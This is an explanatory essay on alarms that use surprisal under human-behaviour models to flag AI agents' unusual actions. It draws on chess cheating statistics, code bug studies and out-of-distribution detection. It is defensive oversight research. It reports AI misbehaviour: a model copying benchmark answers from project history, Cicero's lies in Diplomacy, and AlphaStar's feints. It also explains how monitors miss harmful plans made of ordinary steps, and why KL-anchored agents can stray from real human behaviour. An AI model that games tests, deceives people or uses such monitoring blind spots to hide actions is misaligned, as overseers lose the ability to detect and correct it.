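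Surprisal can also fail to account for difficulty that has little to do with unfamiliar words. The 2022 paper cites research on sentences with several nested clauses, such as "The report that the lawyer that the bank hired wrote vanished." People slow down at the main verb, "vanished", and the surprisal calculated by OpenAI's GPT-2 model does not accurately predict by how much. A reader knows that another verb must be coming, so the difficulty probably lies in remembering which noun it belongs to. The paper also cites a study of English and Japanese in which ordinary language models underestimated reading times more than models with limited access to earlier context did. This limit, which resembles that of human memory, apparently made the models better at predicting human difficulty.

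The human model that predicts most accurately may therefore not be the best one for an alarm. Matching the model to the overseer's skill would help. A more reliable approach would be to have overseers judge a few hundred of the agent's actions in a trial, then choose the human model whose surprisal best predicts which actions confuse them.

It is unclear whether better models of human actions become worse at predicting what confuses people, as larger language models did for reading. Chess models may avoid this problem because they can predict the moves of players at the overseer's level. The risk seems greater for email or software, where the obvious model of human behavior is a large language model that has learned from far more people than any overseer has met.

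### Four combinations

An alarm based on surprisal flags the unexpected actions in the bottom row of the table below, but only those in the bottom right cell are also hard to understand. The fraction of useful flags is therefore the number of actions in that cell divided by the number in the bottom row. No study described here counted both for the same set of actions, so the fraction is unknown. It is probably higher when the overseer lacks a relevant fact about the agent, such as the weight of a block, or has little time to think. Explanations and further study can move an action from the right column to the left. The alarm never flags the actions in the top right cell, which the overseer expects but does not understand.

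| | Understood | Not understood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Expected** | A self-driving car signals before it changes lanes, as all 20 drivers said it should. | A grandmaster picks the same pawn move as AlphaZero but misses a finer idea behind it. |
| **Unexpected** | Lichess users mark a chess move as brilliant although a human-like engine underrates it. | People watch a robot make extra moves with light blocks, not knowing that the block it leaves alone is heavy. |

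## How well does a human model detect non-human decisions in practice?

Chess officials already use a human model to look for moves chosen by an engine instead of a person. Some players secretly consult engines during games, and the International Chess Federation (FIDE) pays Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, to look for signs of this in tournament records. Regan has spent more than a decade working out how unusual a record must be before anyone should act on it. The same problem arises in the alarm's third condition, which requires its flags to be few enough, and right often enough, for overseers to act on them.

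### A player's record as a z-score

Regan's model is simpler than Maia and contains almost no chess knowledge of its own. A strong engine first estimates the value of every legal move. The player's rating then sets the model's parameters, mainly *sensitivity* (how small a difference in value the player can perceive) and *consistency* (how reliably the player avoids large mistakes). In *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (2024), Regan gives the probability of a move that is worse than the best one by an amount δ as

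p = p₁^r, where r = exp((δ/s)^c)

Here p₁ is the probability of the best move, s is sensitivity (a lower number is better) and c is consistency. If p₁ is 0.5, an inferior move with an r of 3 has a probability of 0.125. Regan fitted the parameters to games between players with nearly equal ratings, so that the model matches their average rate of agreement with the engine and the average size of their mistakes.

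Adding up p₁ over all of a player's moves gives the number of times the player should choose the engine's favorite. For someone rated about 2100, that is roughly 50 times in 100 moves, according to Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*. The *z-score* measures how far the real record is from this expectation:

z = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical size of chance variation, about 5 matches in 100 moves. A 2100-rated player who matches the engine 65 times has a z-score of about 3. An honest player would score at least that high about once in 741 records.

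This calculation treats each move as a separate decision, but a player who understands a plan will often find several good moves in a row. In *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2022), Regan compares the problem to insuring 100 homes that each have a 10 percent chance of flooding. The insurer should expect ten floods wherever the homes are, but if they are close together, one storm can flood them all. To measure the effect in chess, Regan assembled millions of artificial records from real games, and now lowers each z-score by 10 to 15 percent, so a score of 3 becomes about 2.6.

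That correction is equivalent to a correlation of only 0.12 to 0.19 between each move and the next. An AI coding agent might need a much larger correction, because a single unusual choice of approach can lead to dozens of unusual steps. If 50 steps all followed from one choice, a z-score calculated as if they were independent would be about seven times too large.

### Why a 1-in-30,000 score is not proof

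Honest players sometimes have extraordinary tournaments, and Regan estimates that notable events produce about 100,000 records a year, each covering one player in one event.

| z-score | How often an honest player reaches it | Honest players who reach it, in 100,000 records a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 1 in 161 | About 620 a year |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | About 135 a year |
| 4 | 1 in 31,574 | About 3 a year |
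| 4.5 | 1 in 300,000 | One every 3 years |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | One every 35 years |

Whether a high score means cheating also depends on how common cheating is. In a talk to FIDE's ethics commission, *Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess* (2017), Regan gave the example of a medical test that is right 99.9 percent of the time, for a cancer that affects 1 person in 10,000. Among 10,000 people, the test should detect the one case and give about ten false positives, so someone who tests positive has only a 1 in 11 chance of having the cancer. If the cancer affected 1 person in 100, there would be about 100 true positives for the same ten false ones, and a positive result would usually be right.

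In *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* (2013), Regan asked for a z-score above 5, "maybe 4.75 or 4.5", before the score could be sufficient evidence by itself, and the 2025 article also uses 5. Most of this threshold follows from Regan's estimate that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, and the view that a guilty verdict should be wrong no more than about once in 200 cases. With a base rate of 1 in 5,000, false positives have to be rarer than 1 in a million (5,000 times 200), which requires a z-score of about 4.75. A base rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 4.9. Both calculations assume that the test catches every cheater, and a less sensitive test would need a higher threshold. For online chess, where Regan estimates that about 1 adult in 50 cheats, a score of 3.75 gives the same confidence.

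The threshold falls to 2.5 when officials have other evidence, such as a phone in a player's pocket. Independent statistical signals can also be combined. If a player's moves and their behavior on a chess website each give a z-score of 3.5, the combined score is (3.5 + 3.5)/√2, or 4.95. An overseer could likewise combine surprisal with other signals, such as whether the agent has opened files it did not need. Time magazine reported in 2022 that FIDE had never penalized a player on statistics alone.

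Regan also divides the work into two stages. A quick screening takes five to ten minutes of computing per game and compares the player's results with the average for their rating. The full test takes four to eight hours per game and considers how difficult each position was. When officials request a full test, it usually shows that the player had faced unusually forcing positions, in which the engine's move was easy to find. Screening flags many innocent players, but this is tolerable because a more careful test comes before any accusation. An alarm for AI agents could use a quick score on every action and a slower check on the flagged ones. The slower check would be harder to build than Regan's, though, because most work has no equivalent of a chess engine.

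### Agreement with engines, or distance from people?

Regan's main test checks whether a player's moves are too much like an engine's, which is related to distance from human play but different from it. A move that loses the game immediately and that almost nobody would play has very high surprisal, but it lowers the player's z-score because the engine would not choose it. A player can also get a high z-score without making a single strange move, by finding the engine's top move 70 times in positions where similar players find it 50 times. The test detects sustained play above the player's known level, whereas the alarm has to detect individual actions that people would not take.

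Regan has also developed a test of departure from human prediction itself, described in *Predicating Predictivity* (2019). One reason was that strong engines agree with each other on only 75 to 80 percent of moves, so a player's score depends on which engine Regan uses. The statistician David Spiegelhalter had devised a z-score for judging whether a forecaster's probabilities are any good. Regan assumes that the forecasts are good and asks whether the player is behaving like a person. For each move, the test calculates

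2 × (Σq² − q(move played))

where q is the model's probability for a move and Σq² adds up the squares of these probabilities over all legal moves. The result averages zero for a player who follows the model's probabilities. Adding the results and dividing by the standard deviation of the total gives the z-score.

This version is based on the Brier score, so it hardly distinguishes unusual moves from extremely unusual ones. In the earlier four-move position, the 1-in-10 move scores 0.72 and the 1-in-10,000 move scores 0.92. A longer draft of *Predicating Predictivity* also discusses a logarithmic score, which is surprisal. With the entropy subtracted, those two moves score 1.4 and 8.3, so the logarithmic version is much better suited to an alarm for single actions.

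In *Doing Science Faithfully* (2026), Regan reports that the test of human predictability is "so far no stronger or weaker" than the test of agreement with engines. This suggests that an alarm based on distance from a human model can detect machine decisions about as well as a direct comparison with the machine. But Regan compares the tests on whole records of play and gives no error rates.

Regan also reports that the model's errors in log probability are mostly within 5 percent. If that held for a move with a predicted probability of 1 in 10,000, the true probability would be between about 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 16,000, which is accurate enough for an alarm. However, the check uses the Brier score, which barely responds to errors in such small probabilities.

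Both tests have trouble with players who seldom cheat. According to Time, Regan typically needs at least four games and can generally catch someone who cheats three times a game over nine games, but a player who cheats only once or twice a game could escape. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) points out that human cheaters try to use the engine as little as possible for this reason. In the comments on *Cheating at Chess* (2022), Regan agrees with the former world champion Viswanathan Anand that even one useful hint at a critical moment in each game is worth about 150 rating points, which would raise a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50 to 70 percent.

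Predicting human moves more accurately makes cheating easier to detect. In *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019), Regan describes a version of the model that accounts for moves that look good at first but turn out badly on a deeper search. In positions with many reasonable moves, it correctly predicted 34.6 percent of elite players' choices, up from 30.9 percent. Regan estimates that such gains can raise a cheater's z-score by 0.5 or more. Moving the threshold from 4.5 to 5 would then cut false positives about twelvefold without missing more cheaters. But a more sensitive model may also be easier to fool. If Regan had not routinely removed memorized opening moves, the new version would have flagged a few short draws in which both players were only repeating them.

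### Ten thousand actions a day

Suppose that an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of which is inscrutable, and that the alarm classifies both inscrutable and ordinary actions correctly 99.9 percent of the time. The overseer will get about ten false flags and one true one each day. At 15 minutes per flag, reviewing them will take almost three hours. A company with 100 such agents would need about 34 full-time reviewers.

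These assumptions are generous. The classifier of brilliant chess moves described earlier wrongly flagged 15 percent of other moves, which here would mean 1,500 false flags a day. Overseers can set the threshold so that the alarm flags only 1 in 1,000 human actions, but it will flag the agent's harmless actions more often than that if the agent has many habits that people don't share. Overseers could measure how often this happens in a trial by reviewing all the flagged actions and a random sample of all the agent's actions.

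Pooling many actions makes false flags much rarer. The earlier agent that always plays the second or third most popular of the four moves never triggers an alarm on single actions, but its entropy-corrected scores average 0.53 nats, while human scores average zero with a standard deviation of 0.57. Its z-score after n moves is therefore about 0.93 × √n, which passes 5 after 30 moves. Regan prefers at least 50 moves because the z-score relies on a bell curve, which is only a rough approximation for small samples.

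An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day takes 30 in about four minutes. The test takes much longer if the agent departs from human behavior less often. If it plays like this on only one action in ten, and like a person otherwise, its average score falls to a tenth and the pooled test needs about 100 times as many actions, which takes about seven hours. If it plays like this on one action in a hundred, the test takes about a month.

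A chess federation can wait until after a tournament to identify a cheater, because it can still take back the prize. It is much worse to learn at the end of the month that an agent has been copying private files. Pooling actions also hides single extreme ones, so overseers would still need an alarm on individual actions.

Small errors in the human model also limit how many actions overseers can usefully pool. Regan warns that random variation in the total grows with the square root of the number of moves, while the effect of an error in the player's assumed rating grows in proportion to the number of moves. If the human model underestimated people's average surprisal by just 2 percent of a standard deviation, an agent that behaved exactly like a person would reach a z-score of 5 after 62,500 actions, or a little over six days. A similar error arose in chess during the pandemic, when official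 ratings were frozen while many young players kept improving, so they played better than their ratings predicted. Regan says that lagging ratings have caused many unwarranted suspicions.

### Surprising code and straying cars

Software provides evidence about smaller decisions. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015), Ray and colleagues used a language model trained on human-written code to study about 8,300 bug fixes from ten Java projects. Code with bugs had higher average surprisal than other code, and the surprisal fell when programmers fixed the bugs. For the same amount of code read, checking the most surprising lines found about as many bugs as following the warnings of PMD and FindBugs, two programs that search for known kinds of error. Checking those programs' warnings on the most surprising lines first also improved the results.

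This is a good result for such a simple measure, but most of the flagged lines can still be free of bugs. Suppose that 1 line in 100 has a bug, and that the most surprising 5 percent of lines contain a quarter of the bugs. A reviewer who reads those lines will find a bug in 1 of every 20, which is five times the rate from reading lines at random. The bugs in the study were also human mistakes that programmers understood well enough to fix, so the study supports using surprisal to find errors more than to find inscrutable actions.

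A later study, *Exploring the Naturalness of Buggy Code with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), replaced the simple language model with a neural network that predicts code one character at a time. The study scores each line by the average entropy of the network's predictions, so the score depends on how uncertain the network was about each character and not on which character the programmer wrote. A bizarre character would add little to the score if the network was confident at that point. The test set had 10,902 lines with bugs and the same number without, so accuracy on it would overstate how many flags are correct in an ordinary project, where bugs are much rarer.

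Code also tends to repeat itself within a project, as *An Evalutation of Programming Language Models' performance on Software Defect Detection* (2019) notes in its review. So the 2018 study combined a model trained on many projects with a local one. An alarm for a coding agent would probably need both, since a line that is common in one company's code may be very odd in another's.

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, a method for acting on predicted distance before anything goes wrong. A driving policy learns to imitate a reference policy. A second network, the safety policy, predicts from the current situation whether the two policies' actions would differ by more than a threshold. If so, the reference policy takes over. The safety policy makes this prediction without consulting the reference policy, which saves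 a lot of effort when the reference is a person or a slow program.

An overseer could get some warning by training a similar network to predict when an agent is about to do something unusual. However, SafeDAgger is built on the assumption that the reference policy is the better driver, so it treats any large difference as a mistake by the learner. The same rule would have taken control from AlphaGo just before move 37. SafeDAgger also compares the learner with one reference action instead of a range of human choices, so the reference policy could take over even when the learner was about to do what half of human drivers would do. Finally, the reference policy can take control immediately, while a human overseer may need time to work out what is happening.

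### Comparing agents with each other

*Hodoscope* is the closest of these systems to an alarm for current AI agents, but it compares them with other agents instead of people. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, wanted to find kinds of misbehavior that nobody had thought to look for, so they did not give the system any labeled examples. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason, leaving out names specific to the task.
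2. Software places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
3. For each point on the map, it subtracts the average density of other groups' actions from the density of the target group's actions. A group can be one AI model, or one model working under particular conditions.
4. It suggests an order for human review, favoring areas where the target group is unusually dense and actions unlike those the reviewer has already seen.

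This led the researchers to a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite code removed from a project. The project's history still contained the original code, and one model, MiniMax-M2.5, had been copying it from there. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent, and four other models' scores fell by about 12 points each.

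Zhong and colleagues then measured how many actions a reviewer must read before reaching the first clear case of misbehavior. Besides Commit0, they used ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, and runs of the iQuest coding model in which the answers were exposed in the same way as in Commit0.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
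| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Actions that fit other groups' clusters least | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope needed 6 to 23 times fewer actions than random review. The method in the third row is the most relevant to the alarm because it looks for actions unlike those of the other groups. It was much worse than Hodoscope on two of the three tests, and on iQuest it was worse than reading at random, even though the researchers had chosen its settings using the correct answers. Zhong and colleagues explain that it cannot distinguish one-off oddities from a pattern the target agent repeats. A surprisal alarm may have the same problem, and grouping similar flags before showing them to an overseer would probably help.

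An alarm on single actions could also miss a model looking up answers in a project's history. Programmers often read that history, so a model of human behavior would give the command for reading it a fairly high probability. The command stood out in MiniMax-M2.5's record because MiniMax-M2.5 ran it much more often than other models did.

But the tests were easier than the 1-in-10,000 case. Random review took 6 to 91 actions on average to find misbehavior, so roughly 1 to 17 percent of the target group's actions must have been misbehavior. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehavior confined to a single run may not form a visible cluster, and that the comparison is much less effective when every group misbehaves equally often. Using recorded human work as the comparison group would avoid the second problem, since a habit shared by all AI agents but not by people would still stand out.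 Hodoscope's method would allow this, but the published tests compared AI agents only with each other.

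## Which hard-to-understand actions raise no alarm?

An alarm based on surprisal doesn't go off for any action that people often take in the same situation, even when the overseer can't tell what the agent is using it for. Theft, sabotage and deception consist mostly of such common actions, so an agent could do serious harm without triggering the alarm, even if its training never rewarded it for avoiding alarms.

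### Ordinary steps, hidden purpose

Game-playing agents already carry out plans whose purpose an observer can't see. In the video game StarCraft II, players can see only part of the map. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to send troops to one area as a distraction while it prepared to attack somewhere else. Human players move troops around constantly, so the individual orders would probably be close to what a model of human behavior predicts.

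Suppose that an AI assistant at a sales company exports the customer list, deletes a few columns, saves the file to a shared folder, gives an outside contractor access to the folder, and deletes its own temporary files. The contractor might print and mail the company's catalogs, or might work for a competitor. If the company's staff would choose about equally often among ten actions at each step, including the one the assistant takes, then all ten actions have a surprisal of about 2.3 nats.

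The five steps total 11.5 nats, which is more than the 9.2 nats of AlphaGo's move 37. But any other five ordinary choices would have the same total, and subtracting the entropy reduces it to zero. Looking for totals that are unusually high or unusually low doesn't help either. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) gives the formula for a test of this kind:

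typicality score = |log p(x) − average log p|

Here p(x) is the probability the model gives to case x, and the average comes from ordinary data the model did not train on. The assistant's plan is exactly average, so it scores zero.

Scoring a whole plan at once often gives the same result as adding up the scores of its steps. The probability of a sequence is the probability of the first action, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. So if the human model already takes the full history into account at each step, the plan's surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of its steps.

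Scoring whole plans helps when the step-by-step model lacks information about earlier steps. For example, staff might share one folder in ten with a contractor, but only one in a thousand of the folders that hold the customer list. If an AI exports the list to a folder and then shares that folder, a model given only the sharing screen assigns the sharing a surprisal of 2.3 nats, while a model also given the export step assigns it 6.9. However, if the company regularly sends the list to a printing contractor, even a model given every earlier step will score the plan as normal.

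The overseer needs to know how much more likely these actions would be under a harmful plan than in ordinary work. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the same point about recognizing unfamiliar data. A case's probability under the ordinary distribution does not, in general, show how likely it is to come from a different one.

Suppose someone leaking the list would take each of the assistant's five steps 30 percent of the time, and someone doing ordinary work would take each 10 percent of the time. Each step triples the odds of a leak, so all five multiply them by 243. If one job in 10,000 is a leak, the chance that this job is a leak rises to about 2.4 percent. That seems enough to justify checking who the contractor is, even though the corrected surprisal would still be zero.

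This method only works for harmful plans that somebody has described in advance. Li and colleagues tested a similar fix by training an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The classifier correctly labeled bottles and cans "anything else", but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. An overseer who has prepared for leaks could likewise miss a kind of plan that nobody had imagined.

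### Situations unlike the training data

A model of human behavior has to give the available actions probabilities that add up to 1, even in a situation that nobody in its training data faced. Training rewards the model only for predicting choices in recorded situations, so it learns whichever features distinguish those choices and applies them everywhere. Li and colleagues explain that a network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane has some feature that distinguishes the two animals.

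Suppose staff almost always approve a routine payment form, and an agent receives a similar-looking form that commits the company to a loan. The human model might give "approve" a probability of 99 percent because the forms look alike, even though most people would stop and ask somebody. If the agent approves the loan, the alarm doesn't go off.

Such misplaced confidence is common in image recognition. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers, using each classifier's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar images. With thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, the classifiers also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average.

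One possible fix is to train a second model that estimates how probable a situation is, and to distrust the model of human behavior when that probability is low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on images. The researchers trained Glow, a generative model that can calculate how likely an image is, and then gave it kinds of images that were not in its training data. The table reports the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means that the model assigns the images a higher likelihood.

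| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |
| Animals and vehicles | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |

Both models assigned higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images than to images of the kind they had trained on. House numbers scored about 2,300 nats per image higher than animals, summed over the 3,072 dimensions of a color image. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem with two other types of generative model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to animals and vehicles.

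*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain why these models never produce the unfamiliar images they rate so highly. The ratings are densities, which must be multiplied by a volume to give a probability. A spike 100 times as high as its surroundings but only a millionth as wide holds one ten-thousandth as much probability. Simple images can vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so a model can put such a spike around them.

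Kamkari and colleagues therefore combine the density with an estimate of how many ways the model allows an image to vary. The combination matched or beat the best earlier detectors that used the same kinds of model. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, instead distorted each image more the less it resembled a stored set of familiar ones. This put the ratings in the right order on standard tests. The method still worked when the model received only noise instead of the image, so the comparison with stored examples probably accounts for much of the improvement.

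Chess moves have probabilities but no volumes, so this paradox does not affect their surprisal. It matters if overseers use a generative model to screen camera images or sensor readings for unfamiliar situations. A more accurate model would not necessarily detect them better. As Li and colleagues deliberately made one model fit its training data less well, it became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images.

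Another common repair is an *ensemble*, a set of models trained separately on the same task. If their predictions of what a person would do differ, the software can warn the overseer that the situation may be unfamiliar. But models trained on plenty of data can also make the same wrong prediction. Li and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in a simple image classifier's settings. As they added training data, this uncertainty shrank and became less useful for detecting unfamiliar images.

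Comparing the situation with stored examples, as Kim does, has its own weakness because somebody has to define similarity. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then used distance from its training examples to detect dogs. This method scored 0.54, where guessing would score 0.50, because the network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs. Larger networks trained on more varied data generally do better, but even the largest one the team tested could not separate all the unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

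A little evidence from chess suggests that human models still work in moderately unfamiliar positions. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) paired Maia with the much stronger engine Leela against Stockfish, choosing at random between the partners' suggested moves, which could lead to positions that human players rarely reach. Maia's suggestions still showed most of the human biases the paper examined. For example, it suggested fewer moves along the sides of the board than Leela did, although it was no more reluctant to move pieces backward. This checks only general style, compares Maia with an engine instead of with people in the same positions, and does not test the probabilities of rare moves.

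### The same weakness can cause false alarms

When the model of human behavior is confident in an unfamiliar situation, the alarm misses strange actions that match the model's prediction and flags reasonable ones that don't. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied the second error in simulated robots. These robots are anchored agents, and their anchor is a model of recorded demonstrations.

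For a continuous action, such as how far to bend a joint, the model usually predicts a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The surprisal of an action a, minus that of the most likely action, is

(a − μ)² / (2σ²)

Suppose the agent's action differs from the mean by 0.3. If σ is also 0.3, the score is 0.5 nats. If σ falls to 0.03, the score is 50, and at 0.01 it is 450. σ should grow in unfamiliar situations, where the model has little basis for its prediction. Rudner and colleagues found that it instead shrank toward zero as training went on, which they call *variance collapse*. An alarm using such a model would give a very high score to almost any action that differed from an uninformed guess.

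Rudner and colleagues showed how much damage this can do with a simulated five-fingered hand learning to open a door from 25 demonstrations. They compared several ways of estimating σ while keeping the predicted means identical. The hand opened the door at most 20 percent of the time when σ came from a standard neural network or an ensemble, but almost every time when it came from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the recorded examples. Preventing σ from falling below a fixed minimum was not enough to fix the problem.

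These results show that variance collapse can ruin training, but they don't measure how many false alarms it would cause. A Gaussian process is also slower, taking 47 seconds per round of training instead of 12 in a task with 15,000 recorded actions.

Using a Gaussian process in the alarm would fix the false alarms, but it would also make the alarm miss some dangerous actions. If σ rises to 3 in an unfamiliar situation, the same action scores only 0.005 nats, and many dangerous actions would score about as low. The software should therefore show the overseer both σ and the surprisal, and send the action for review when either is high. An agent trained to imitate people could also ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

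### Lies that people would tell

A model of human behavior learns from what people do, including lying and cutting corners. The earlier example of drivers who forget to signal is a mild case. Cicero provides more serious ones, although the rules of Diplomacy allow players to lie.

Meta wanted Cicero to be honest. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the developers trained their message-labeling software on human games in which players seemed to tell the truth about their orders, and Cicero wrote its messages to fit the moves it intended to make that turn. The developers concluded that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

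Park and colleagues examined the game records and disagreed. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England believed this, it told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. In another case, it agreed to a demilitarized zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

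Some broken promises are compatible with Meta's account, because Cicero updated its plan every time it sent or received a message. A promise could be true when Cicero made it and false by the time it submitted its orders. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had agreed with Germany on the attack before it reassured England.

Whether Cicero planned the deception is less clear. Its planner considered only the current turn's moves, and a model imitating human players supplied its intentions for later turns. The reassurance to England may therefore have come from imitating what people write in that position, and the girlfriend story almost certainly came from imitation. Park and colleagues define deception by patterns of behavior, so their conclusion doesn't depend on whether Cicero planned it. Imitation is the more troubling explanation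 for an alarm, because deceptive messages that resemble what people write would probably have low surprisal.

According to the Meta paper, when Cicero planned a hostile move, writing an honest message about it could take the language model outside its training data, because people rarely announce their attacks. An alarm based on human messages would therefore be more likely to flag an honest warning of an attack than a friendly lie. Meta also filtered out messages that would make Cicero's planned move less successful, which could have removed some honest warnings.

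Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, later organized 24 games between Cicero and 69 human players. Their software compared the moves players promised with the orders they submitted, and found broken commitments in 0.8 percent of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5 percent of people's messages to each other. Cicero's rate of deception was not unusually high for a Diplomacy player, so comparing it with human rates would have raised no concern.

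Asking people to watch for lies did not work well either. The players received 2,276 messages from other people and marked 162 of them as lies. The senders had marked about 45 of their own messages to people as lies, and only five messages were marked by both sender and recipient. The players' suspicions were right about 3 percent of the time, barely better than picking messages at random. They also suspected Cicero's messages twice as often as other people's, although Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did.

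The best fix is a separate check that compares what the agent says with what it does, regardless of how common such lies are among people. On a sample of about 4,800 messages, Wongkamjan and colleagues' software found 71 percent of the broken commitments, and 51 percent of its flags were correct, much better than the players did. However, a broken commitment is not always a lie.

However, the software looks back only one message and recognizes only promises about particular moves. It misses false offers of alliance and deceptions that develop over a long conversation. It would probably have trouble with the North Sea plot, which involved separate conversations with two players. An overseer who could read both conversations would have understood the plot easily, but England could see only the friendly one. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) instead uses a reward model from Cicero to identify proposals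 that are likely to be deceptive.

Overseers with access to an agent's plans could also run the check before the agent sends anything. Meta built a filter that blocked messages if they made Cicero's intended moves seem less likely. On 1,013 messages labeled by experts, it caught 65 percent of those it was meant to catch, but it blocked 24 percent of all messages. That rate is tolerable when the software can write another message, but it would be far too high if a person had to review every blocked message. The filter also can't catch a misleading message that is consistent with the plan for the current turn.

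### Normal for a specialist

Actions that are routine for specialists can make no sense to the overseer, just as experts' hints may have puzzled the Hanabi beginners. Suppose an agent managing a company's servers runs a command that database administrators use every week, but the overseer is a project manager who has never seen it. A human model trained on administrators' work assigns the command low surprisal, so the alarm does not go off. This can happen even if the agent is using the command for the wrong purpose.

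Modeling the particular overseer would help, because surprisal would then depend on what that person would do. The first Maia models lost only a little accuracy on players of a different skill level. In the worst case that *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* reports, the model trained on players rated 1900 still matched 46 percent of the moves of players rated 1100. This suggests that the mismatch makes little difference to the model's top guess on most moves, but the alarm depends on the moves where it does make a difference.

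An overseer could look for these exceptions by having Maia-3 score each move twice, at their own rating and at an expert's. Monroe and colleagues adjusted Maia-3's training data to represent all skill levels equally, which should make its predictions for unusually weak or strong players more reliable.

Suppose that 20 percent of experts would play a move but only 1 in 2,000 players at the overseer's level would. Its surprisal is 1.6 nats under a model of experts and 7.6 under a model of players at the overseer's level. An alarm set at 7 nats would miss the move if it used only the expert model. With both scores, the software could show the overseer that experts often play such moves and send this one to an expert to explain. If the surprisal were high under both models, an ordinary expert might not be able to explain the move.

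Nobody appears to have tested whether such a pair of scores predicts which moves confuse an overseer. An alarm set to the overseer's own level would also flag moves that the overseer would not have found but could easily understand, and a strong agent would make many of those. Outside chess, few people have a rating that summarizes their skill. A company could group its records by job and years of experience instead, but it would need enough records from each group to estimate how rare an action is in that group.

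## What happens when an agent is optimized to stay close to the human model?

Many developers train chatbots much as researchers trained the anchored agents that play Diplomacy and Hanabi. They start with a language model that predicts human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its score on a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A penalty on KL divergence keeps the chatbot close to the original language model. Every reward model scores some answers wrongly, and developers hope that a chatbot that writes much as people do will seldom give the answers with the worst scoring errors.

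Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that developers can't rely on a penalty for departing from the human model to control a very capable agent. The penalty keeps the agent close to predicted human behavior, but the agent may still act much less like real people. The alarm relies on the same kind of prediction, so it shares this weakness.

### Close to the model, infinitely far from the people

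Suppose a company's employees never delete its backups, but the human model gives deletion a probability of 1 in 200 because it was trained on a limited number of their decisions. An agent that copies the human model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it and deletes the backups in 1 of every 200 cases. Since the employees never do this, the agent's KL divergence from them is infinite.

Training the human model doesn't prevent this, because it minimizes the human-first divergence, which is only 0.005 nats here. Cohen and colleagues use an example of this form to show that an agent can be infinitely far from people even when it is arbitrarily close to the human model and the human model is arbitrarily close to people. An alarm set at move 37's level of 9.2 nats wouldn't prevent it either, because deleting the backups has a surprisal of 5.3 nats.

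### Why a careful predictor can't rule out simple behavior

More data would help in the backup example. After 10,000 relevant decisions without a deletion, the model could lower its estimate to roughly 1 in 10,000. The paper's main theorem concerns new situations, where more data helps very little.

The theorem assumes an ideal predictor called *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every computer program that might describe how people behave. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of its length, and it loses weight if it predicts the recorded decisions badly. The final prediction is the weighted average over all the programs. No real computer can do this, but theorists use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. The proof goes roughly like this:

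1. Choose an event that has never happened before. Take any program that predicts people and add an instruction to it: once the event happens, predict actions that earn close to the maximum reward.
2. If the instruction takes b bits, the new program starts with 2^−b times the weight of the old one. The two make identical predictions until the event happens, so no amount of earlier data can change this ratio.
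3. When the event happens, programs with the added instruction still hold a share of at least about 2^−b of the total weight. The human model therefore gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^−b times the probability that a reward-seeking agent would give it.
4. From then on, the agent's total KL divergence from the human model is at most b × ln 2, or 0.69 nats per bit, however many actions it takes.

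The instruction can be fairly short because it only has to describe the event, the reward, a way of searching for good actions, and a number that determines when the search can stop. It doesn't have to list the actions themselves. If this takes 1,000 bits, the total divergence is at most 693 nats. That is a lot for a chatbot writing one answer, but for an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, it averages at most 0.07 nats per action over the first day and less over longer periods.

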